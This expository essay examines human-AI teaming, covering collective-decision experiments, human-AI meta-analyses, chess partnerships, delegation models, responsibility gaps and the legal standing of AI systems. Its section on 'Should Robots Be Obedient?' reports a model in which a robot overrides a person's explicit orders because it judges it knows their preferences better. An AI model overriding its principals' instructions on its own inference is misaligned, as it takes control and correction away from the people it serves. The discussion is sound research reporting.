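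Multiplying the scores relies on the strong assumption that good execution can't make up for a bad intention. But a builder who notices that the table won't fit may save the plan. Multiplying also assumes that each partner's score stays the same whoever the other partner is. Someone also has to define a good intention before a machine can score 0.97 for choosing one.

### When the weaker partner still has a role

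The improved machine is better than the person at both jobs, but the person may still have something to contribute. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817. In his example, Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but it still gained by making wine, where its lead was larger, and buying English cloth.

Suppose that setting an intention and carrying it out each take an hour. The improved machine is available for eight hours a day, and the firm that owns it can use any number of projects. Working alone, the machine finishes four projects worth 0.960 each, for a total of about 3.84. If a person spends the day setting intentions, the machine can execute eight projects worth 0.891 each, for a total of 7.13. If the machine sets eight intentions and the person executes them, the total is only 3.88. The person should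 set the intentions, because the person's score at that task is 93% of the machine's, compared with about 51% for execution.

This works because the machine's time is scarce. There are several ways for the advantage to disappear:

- The firm can run a second copy of the machine for less than the person costs. The copy sets the intentions, and the day's total rises to 7.68.
- The firm has only one project, such as a single bridge, and cares more about its quality than about the machine's time. It will want the version worth 0.960.
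- Working with the person takes up the machine's time. If the machine spends more than about 51 minutes per project asking what the person meant, the firm does better without the person.

Computing power is never free, so machine time will always be somewhat scarce. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a person's contribution is worth much. If copies of an AI system get cheaper every year, the most a firm would pay the person falls too.

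### How unequal two partners can be

In the project example, each partner has a separate job. Partners can also do the same job and combine their answers, as two doctors do when they read the same scan. A weak partner's answers then help the pair only if the information in them outweighs the mistakes.

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how two people's joint decisions depend on the difference in their abilities. In the task, as *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes it, two people sat in a dark room, each with their own screen, and saw two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches, and in one display, one patch had slightly stronger contrast. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

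An observer with higher sensitivity can choose correctly when the difference in contrast is smaller. If s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two people, the model that fitted the results gives the pair a sensitivity of

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2.

The formula follows if partners can share how confident they are but not exactly what they saw. Each person's impression is the true difference in contrast plus random noise. Their confidence is that impression divided by their usual amount of noise, so the noise in confidence has the same spread for everyone. Adding the two confidences adds the two sensitivities but increases the spread of the noise only by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel out.

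The pair beats its better member if (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2 is greater than the larger of the two sensitivities, s₁ and s₂. This happens when the smaller sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 times the larger, or about 41% of it. For example, partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach 1.27 together. Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92, so the better one should ignore the other.

The abstract of *Optimally interacting minds* reports that two observers of nearly equal sensitivity did better together than alone if they could talk freely, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. Two observers with very different sensitivities did worse together than the better one did alone. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that the boundary between these outcomes is a sensitivity ratio of 0.4.

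A weak partner would never make a pair less sensitive than its better member if partners could communicate both their impressions and how reliable each one was. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), so partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 would reach 1.04. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that unequal pairs fell well short of this ideal but did about as well as confidence-sharing predicts. It suggests that people communicate an impression and its reliability as a single ratio, which the listener can't separate. For example, someone who says "I'm fairly sure" may have seen a faint difference clearly or a large one badly.

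People also misjudge how much weight a partner's opinion deserves. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of differences in competence. They did so even when they had explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money for accurate joint decisions. As a result, the better partner gave the other's opinion too much weight and the worse partner gave it too little. This equality bias does the most harm when the difference is large. All the participants were people, though, and someone with the final say over a machine's advice may weigh it quite differently.

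Both partners here have the same role, so swapping them changes nothing. The 41% threshold is for deciding whether the better partner should work with a partner or alone. It is also limited to a simple visual choice in which the partners' errors are independent. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistakes, and would then gain less from working together than the formula predicts.

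### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The formula gives the same answer whether the stronger partner is a person or a machine, but in experiments with AI systems the results differ depending on which is stronger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

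| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, human-AI pairs did better than the person alone but not better than the stronger partner alone. The pair outperformed both partners when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

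| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A fake-review test has only two possible answers, so the confidence-sharing formula can give a rough prediction for it. If the noise follows a bell curve, the AI's accuracy of 73% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.61, and the person's 55% to about 0.13. The person's sensitivity is about a fifth of the AI's, well below the 41% threshold. The formula predicts that the pair will be right about 70% of the time, and the actual figure was 69%. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the participants saw the AI's prediction and then decided on their own instead of discussing it.

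In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision after getting input from the AI. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the gap in ability may also have been larger in pairs where the AI was stronger, which would lower their results no matter who made the final decision.

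People nearly always had the final say, so the analysis can't show what would have happened if the AI had held that role. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, the AI was stronger than the people, yet the pair did better than the AI alone when the AI decided which of them would answer. A stronger AI therefore doesn't rule out synergy. The loss of 0.54 reflects how researchers arranged the work as well as the difference in ability.

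The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose from a set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, although the gain could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell a benefit from a loss.

Most of those experiments predate widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report an update with 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative systems. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53. Among the 171 results that also included AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments, so more capable AI had not closed the gap. Pairs that divided the work did better on both measures, but Vaccaro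 and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The update also suggests that the earlier gain of 0.46 with stronger people may have shrunk or disappeared. In the newer experiments, pairs did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, comparing the pair with the person alone is the same as comparing it with the better partner. This conclusion relies on 54 experiments that measured AI alone, and on AI agents that found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

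### Replacing one member of a team

Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of its two partners can't show how an AI partner compares with a human one. To test that, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement.

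People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. But a human team has two workers, so it produced about a third more in total than one person with an AI. Which result matters depends on whether the employer has too few workers or too few advertisements.

Human raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where users saw them almost five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Those from human-AI teams were more alike. The weakness with images may well be out of date, since the agent used a 2024 model and DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023.

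The AI's presence also changed what the remaining person did, as critics of the substitution myth would expect. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50% in human teams. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. They weren't told in advance what their partner was, but about 95% of them later correctly identified it as an AI.

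In human teams, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more advertisements. With an AI partner, this association disappeared, and people who wrote more of these messages got lower ratings for their advertisements. People chose how to write, so the messages may not have caused the lower ratings, but the results suggest that someone who works well with people may need different habits to work well with an AI.

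The experiment changed who filled one position rather than having two participants trade places. Nobody worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI added anything to what one person would have done. Ju and Aral say that their results, in light of earlier studies, suggest the AI partly substituted for a human colleague.

### A strong partner and a suitable one

If performance depends on the partner, the most capable candidate for a role may be the wrong choice. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* with chess teams that each paired a strong program with a weak one. The strong program was a small version of Leela, an open-source program that plays far better than people. The weak one was a version of Maia, which imitates human players, and was trained on games by players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

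The teams played two forms of chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and the partners couldn't consult each other. In the other, hand-and-brain chess, the strong program named the type of piece to move and the weak one chose the move.

Hamade and colleagues built three programs to replace Leela as the strong partner:

- The tree program used Maia's own predictions to search ahead, so it assumed that everyone would play like Maia.
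- The expector had models of the other players. It chose the move or type of piece with the best expected result over a short period, given what they were likely to do.
- The attuned program started as Leela and trained further on games that Leela and Maia had played as a team.

All three beat Leela when both sides had a weak partner, but those that could play ordinary chess lost heavily to Leela at it. Counting a draw as half a win, the expector scored 66.5% in the coin-toss version but 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The tree program scored about 60% in hand-and-brain chess and 0.5% in ordinary chess.

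One explanation would be that weak players do better with weak partners. The researchers tested this by putting Maia in the strong partner's place, and it lost. The successful programs therefore had something that Leela and Maia both lacked.

That quality sometimes included causing the other side to make mistakes. In the coin-toss games, the expector helped its own partner and also set traps for the opposing side's weak player. In hand-and-brain chess, the tree program's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, and its advantage seems to have come from the opposing side's mistakes. Ordinary teamwork, as in a hospital or an office, usually has no opponent, so this part of the advantage may not carry over.

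The programs' success also depended on how well they were fitted to their partner. The expector played with imitations of 23 real people, using a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score was 53.3%, much lower than with the partner it was designed for, though it did significantly better than Leela in 18 of the 23 cases. The programs trained with Maia no longer beat Leela when paired with a weak partner that played at Maia's level but in a very different style. All the partners were programs, so whether these designs help people is still untested.

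The stronger program was always the brain, so these games don't test what happens if the partners swap roles. A strong hand could find the best move for a poorly chosen piece, but it couldn't move any other type of piece. A strong brain can rule out most mistakes, though the hand may still misplay the piece it names. Which restriction matters more could depend on the position. To find out, researchers would need the same two programs to play full games in both arrangements, against the same opponents.

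### Designing a machine for the tasks it will get

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why the machine that performs best alone can be a poor teammate. In the paper's model, a person sees some of the relevant facts and a machine sees others. The person chooses whether to act or hand the decision to the machine, and doesn't check what the machine then does.

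One of their examples is a shopping agent that must decide the highest price worth paying. The table uses the numbers from another of their examples as prices in dollars. The shopper knows only the kind of purchase, and the agent knows only the state of the market. All 16 cases are equally likely.

| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
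| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a mistake is the square of the difference between the price chosen and the right price. If the shopper always decides, the best policy is to choose the average of each row. That is perfect for purchase C but bad for the others, and the average penalty is 204.

An agent that has to decide every case does best with the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its average cost is 202. A sensible shopper will decide purchase C and leave the other three to the agent, which lowers the team's average cost to 54.5. But the agent's prices for A, B and D are too high because its designer included C in the averages, even though the agent never decides C. If the designer leaves out C, the agent's prices become about 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0.

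| Agent | Average cost if it decides everything | Average cost with the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to work alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Designed for A, B and D | 268 | 5.3 |

The agent that performs worse alone reduces the team's loss by about 90%. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much better the right delegate can be than the machine that performs best alone. They also show that finding the right delegate is computationally hard in general, because the designer has to choose the best set of cases for the machine to handle and the number of possible sets grows very quickly. Designers could instead watch which cases people hand over, redesign the machine for those, and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, though the process can settle on a design that isn't the best.

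The model assumes that people know which kinds of case the machine will handle better than they would. The image experiments, where people often kept the wrong pictures, suggest that this is optimistic. Delegation mistakes are also more costly with the specialised agent. If the shopper hands over purchase C as well, the team's average cost rises to 268, compared with 202 for the general agent. A designer who doubts that people will delegate well may reasonably prefer the machine that performs better on its own.

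Greenwood and colleagues consider only a person who hands work to a machine, but we can use the same grid to see what happens if the agent decides which cases to hand over. The agent sees the market, so it should keep market 3, where the right price is always 40, and hand the rest to the shopper. If the shopper still uses the average of each full row, the loss is 57, close to the 54.5 for the original arrangement. If the shopper adjusts to the cases the agent hands over, the loss falls to 8, compared with 5.3. The swap makes only a modest difference here, but the difference could be much larger in a grid with other numbers. In practice, it's also easier to redesign software for exactly the cases it will get than to retrain a person for theirs.

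### How human-engine chess teams changed

People and machines have long played chess as partners, while the machines improved. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov organised a match in León, Spain, in which he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer during play. It ended in a 3–3 draw, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

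A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. The winners, American amateurs Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, ran several programs and decided which lines to examine further. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs' skill at managing the programs mattered more than their strength at chess.

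This resembles the first version of the invented project, with the person better at directing the work and the machine better at carrying it out. But chess engines kept improving, including at the long-term judgements that people had supplied. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) notes that the strongest current engines, particularly Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue. A person who overrules such an engine in an ordinary position will nearly always choose a worse move. This is closer to the second version, where the machine does better alone.

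In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. By the 2020s, nearly all games at the top level were draws. This makes any human contribution hard to detect, but it doesn't prove there is none, because two sides that make no serious mistakes will probably draw anyway. If almost every arrangement draws, swapping the person and the engine will appear to make no difference, even if one of them is choosing all the moves.

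There is less research on this question than chess's long history would suggest. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of studies on chess and strategic reasoning from 2023 to 2026. Only seven groups evaluated whether people and AI do better together, and none of those involved a language model.

People still choose what to use chess engines for. A grandmaster preparing for a match may look for an opening their opponent dislikes, even if an engine rates another slightly higher. The engine can search for such openings too, once someone has described the opponent. However strong the engine is, the grandmaster still decides whether to look for the best move, an awkward one for the opponent, or a fun game.

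### Following orders or inferring aims

A chess engine has its goal built in, but an assistant in a home or an office has to learn what its user wants, and the user's instructions may contain mistakes. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, 2017) models this problem with a person whose preferences are fixed but can't be observed directly by the robot. At each step the person gives an order, which is usually but not always the best one by those preferences. An obedient robot carries out each order, while another robot treats the orders as evidence about the preferences and chooses the action that seems best given all of them.

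"Should Robots be Obedient?" shows that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot gains nothing by disobeying. The proof requires the robot to have a correct model of what the person might care about and how the person makes mistakes. Such a robot can still obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better.

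Suppose a robot serves a drink every morning to someone who always prefers either coffee or tea but orders the preferred drink only 80% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which drink the person prefers. If it always follows the order, it serves the right drink on 80% of days. If it instead serves whichever drink has been ordered most often so far, including that day, it will be right about 90% of the time on the third day and 94% on the fifth. For example, if the person orders coffee, coffee and then tea, the evidence favours coffee by 4 to 1, so the robot serves coffee on the third day.

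Suppose the person likes coffee on cold days and iced tea on hot ones, and always orders the one they want. Because the robot's model doesn't include the weather, on the first hot day after a cold week it will treat the order for tea as a mistake and serve coffee. A robot that followed every order would have served the right drink each time.

Milli and her colleagues examined mistakes of this kind in the robot's model. Including something irrelevant tended to make the robot more obedient, and was less harmful than leaving out something the person cared about. They also looked at how a robot might detect that its model was wrong, and suggested that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

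In the model, the person still sets the intention when the robot serves coffee after an order for tea. The person's preferences determine which drink is right, and the robot disobeys an order only to satisfy those preferences better. This is ambitious execution, like that of a builder who moves a socket because the plan would have put it behind the fridge. The same applies to the improved machine in the invented project, if its score of 0.97 means that it is good at working out what the person wants. The machine can complete the project alone, but it still needs evidence about the person's wishes, and its score will fall if those wishes change and it doesn't find out.

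## Roles that require responsibility and legal standing

Suppose Nora's accountant knows her finances better than she does and correctly predicts that she will buy a certain flat. If he signs the contract in her name without permission, she hasn't bought the flat, but if she first gives him a power of attorney, his signature commits her to the purchase. His skill is the same in both cases, but he has standing only in the second. Standing is the recognised authority or liability that lets someone in a role decide, commit or be held to account.

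One person can do a task well while another has the authority to decide it and a third is answerable for the result. A spectator in a courtroom may reach the right verdict, but the case goes on until the jury reaches one. The spectator could become a better judge of evidence through practice, but would still need other people to grant the authority to give a verdict.

An executor often needs little authority of its own, because it acts on the authority of whoever set the goal. Setting the goal usually requires more. For example, a client chooses her kitchen design because she owns the house and is paying for the work, even if a machine could predict better than she can which design she will like. An accurate prediction can't settle whose wishes should count, because its accuracy is measured against hers.

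The client may still tell the machine to choose for her, as she might tell a designer, so a machine can be given authority. It is harder to make a machine answerable for what it does. If the accountant misuses his power of attorney, Nora can sue him, but if a program misuses its access to her bank account, she has to find a person or a company to sue.

### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes there is nobody to find. His argument runs roughly as follows.

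1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee how it will behave.
2. Some machines go on learning in use, and come to act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine has enough control over it.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
5. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

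Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to stop using such machines or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

The first premise is the weakest. A man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead can't foresee whom it will bite, but he is responsible for letting it off. A firm that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable is responsible in much the same way. But this reply only covers harm caused by carelessness. A hospital might test a system thoroughly, have good reasons to use it, and still lose a patient to an error that no one could have foreseen. Some forms of liability don't require fault, so the law can still make the hospital compensate the family, but this doesn't identify anyone who did wrong. Some deaths are nobody's fault even when no machine is involved. The gap in responsibility matters most in roles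 where people expect someone to answer for the decision, such as a surgeon's.

### The pilots of Flight 447

People may also fill a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

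One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009.

1. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots. The aircraft also left the mode in which its computer overrides any command that would cause a stall.
2. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, but he kept pulling.
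3. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, and it rose to 23. The other pilot tried to take over. The controls gave neither of them any sense of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled.
4. The angle reached 41 degrees, which the computer rejected as an invalid reading, so the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The correct action therefore set off the alarm.
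5. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The French investigators named several causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

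Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators divide the roles. US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over control in time and the aircraft crashes, by those rules only the pilot can have failed. But the two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which is poor preparation for a sudden emergency.

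Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, and she doesn't say they were blameless. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

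A later case led to a criminal conviction, not only bad press. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but her role gave her full liability and very little practical control. She had to watch a car that nearly always drove itself and react within seconds when it didn't, which people do badly.

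### An experiment on blame

Elish's operators take the blame for a machine, but a person who chooses to use a machine might instead escape blame by blaming it. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual logic puzzles and then decided whether their own work or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make errors as often as the people in the room did, so that the two groups differed only in the kind of delegate. They also showed participants how well the possible delegates had performed.

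Participants then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to 40 units (€4) either way. They gave an answer for each combination of choice and result before learning which had happened.

| Kind of delegate and result | Average reward for using own work | Average reward for delegating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, good result | 20.28 | 20.94 | +0.66 |
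| Machine, good result | 23.78 | 27.00 | +3.22 |
| Human, bad result | 7.29 | 8.26 | +0.97 |
| Machine, bad result | 8.53 | 12.96 | +4.43 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because they report no test of whether 4.43 is reliably larger than 0.97. The gap is 3.46 units, or about 35 cents, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.7, so chance could easily have produced it. Participants also didn't seem to expect protection from blame, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that wasn't significant either.

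The effect, if it is real, is compatible with the one Elish describes. Her pilots worked under rules and designs that other people had chosen, whereas the delegators in the experiment chose to rely on the machine themselves. In both cases, whoever decided to rely on the machine is held less responsible. A company could benefit from both effects by blaming its software for a bad decision and its staff for failing to catch it.

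### What people would leave to an agent

Many people would keep part of a task even if a machine could do all of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Between April and July 2026, each participant considered nine everyday tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

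| Area | Wanted AI to do the entire task | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |

In 85% of answers, people kept some role for themselves even though the question told them to assume the AI was capable of the task. They may not have fully accepted that assumption. Trust in the AI strongly predicted how much they would delegate, and an AI system that can finish a task may still do it badly. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling also delegated less, and that reason for doing a task oneself is unrelated to authority. How much a task affected other people's well-being made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

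Wheeler and colleagues also asked those who wanted at least some AI involvement how the system should work. They report that participants often wanted to keep oversight or the final decision, and one wanted an AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a final say. In about 66%, people asked for help or collaboration, which may imply that the person decides, and in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. The survey asked how much of the work people would hand over but did not directly ask who should have authority, so it is only indirect evidence about standing. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude to it.

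### Legal limits on roles

Private preferences can vary from task to task, but the law fixes who may hold certain roles. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US common law, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent who acts for one. The Restatement treats programs as "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement's definition of a person includes human beings, companies and any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. Programs don't meet this definition, however well they do the work, because no law has given them that capacity.

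The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, and listed his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court ruled that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a human being. The court relied on the wording of the statute and didn't need to decide whether DABUS had invented anything.

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and applies the usual test of whether a person conceived the invention. Conception requires a definite idea of the solution, so someone who contributes only a general goal or research plan doesn't qualify as the inventor. If an AI system supplies the whole solution, there may be no inventor and therefore no valid patent.

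*Thaler v. Perlmutter* concerned a picture that Thaler said another of his systems had made without him. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court noted that the statute assumes authors can own property, sign documents, have heirs and die. Most of these concern an author's legal and social position rather than creative ability.

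Companies are not human either, and the law admits them to some of these roles but not others.

| Role in US law | Human being | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal or agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner of a patent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inventor | Yes | No | No |
| Author for copyright | Yes | Yes, as the employer of a human author | No |

The European Union's AI Act reserves a different role, oversight, for people. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it treats ability and authority as separate requirements.

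These rules could prevent moral crumple zones if overseers have the time and information to intervene. Otherwise, they could create more, because the law will have named the person to blame. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

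### How companies came to hold such roles

Companies are the best evidence that legal standing doesn't require a human body. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with views and aims that aren't simply the sum of its members'. Suppose a company will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable, and three directors judge as follows.

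| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and adopts the conclusion they support, the company will launch a product that most of its directors would have rejected. The decision is the company's, and the procedure keeps its conclusions consistent with its reasons. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions, none of which specifies what the agent must be made of: it faces a choice that matters morally, it can understand and judge the options, and it has the control it needs to choose between them.

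List applied the same reasoning to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He tentatively argued that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents with limited rights and legal personhood. Until then, he suggested, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to work as moral agents or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

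Companies show that legal standing is not limited to humans, but they are weaker evidence that AI systems could have it soon. A company has money that a court can take, as well as a registered address and records that let others identify it years later. It also has directors, who can sign for it, testify about it and sometimes go to prison. An AI system usually owns nothing. Its operator can delete it or run a thousand copies, and it would be unclear which copy owed the debt. Legislators could solve the practical problem of payment by requiring registration and a compensation fund. But a company still acts through people, so it offers little guidance on what to do when nobody holds the director's position.

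### Joint action with a junior partner

Someone who lacks full standing may still take part in an activity. A parent and a four-year-old can bake a cake together, and if the child knocks a hot tray onto the floor, the parent is responsible for having left it within reach. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, cite joint action between a parent and a child to make a similar point, that the partner who causes a mistake isn't always morally responsible for it.

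Strasser and Wilby reject two common reasons for saying that a machine can only be a tool. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that acting intentionally requires a large, coherent web of beliefs. They reply that infants appear to act jointly with others before they have one. John Searle thought that acting intentionally requires a biological mind. They answer that the way living things meet the conditions for agency may be only one of several. They propose that joint action can be asymmetric, with one partner meeting weaker conditions than the other. Strasser (2020), in *From tools to social agents*, had already set out to find the minimum agency and coordination with others that an artificial partner would need.

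Strasser and Wilby say a person should treat such a partner as fully rational about means and "completely silent" about ends, because the designer or user supplies a machine's objective. A navigation app may be an expert on routes, but it has no view on whether the driver should visit her mother. This view matches the usual split between a person who sets the intention and a machine that executes it. It also rules out an equal swap of roles, because the machine couldn't do the person's part.

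The description fits current language models less well than it fits a navigation app. A model can tell a user that a plan is unkind, suggest a better aim or refuse to help. Strasser and Wilby could reply that these objections also come from goals the model's developers gave it, but people can question their own values even though those values come partly from parents and teachers. A stronger argument for their side is that the model lacks authority over the driver's plans, since she is free to ignore its opinion of them, however good that opinion is.

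*Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel, 2023) explores the space between using a tool and acting with a full social partner, and suggests that future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions. The term "junior" suits a partner who contributes real work while someone else answers for the whole. It also implies that the partner could advance to a senior role. When children grow into adult roles, however, they also take on adult liability. A system that gained more authority to choose goals without becoming answerable would widen the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

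### When software hires people

RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, is advertised as a way for AI agents to hire people, for example to run an errand or photograph a building. This seems to put the junior partner, the AI, in charge. Two studies examined the site's public listings.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through software connections, 52 using API keys and 47 using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The other 204 came through the website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

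A posting submitted by software doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post it, since a person can write a task and have a script submit it. Software can also operate the website through a browser, so the true share of automated postings may be higher. Workers couldn't tell from the site's labels who or what had posted a listing, because the labels described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software.

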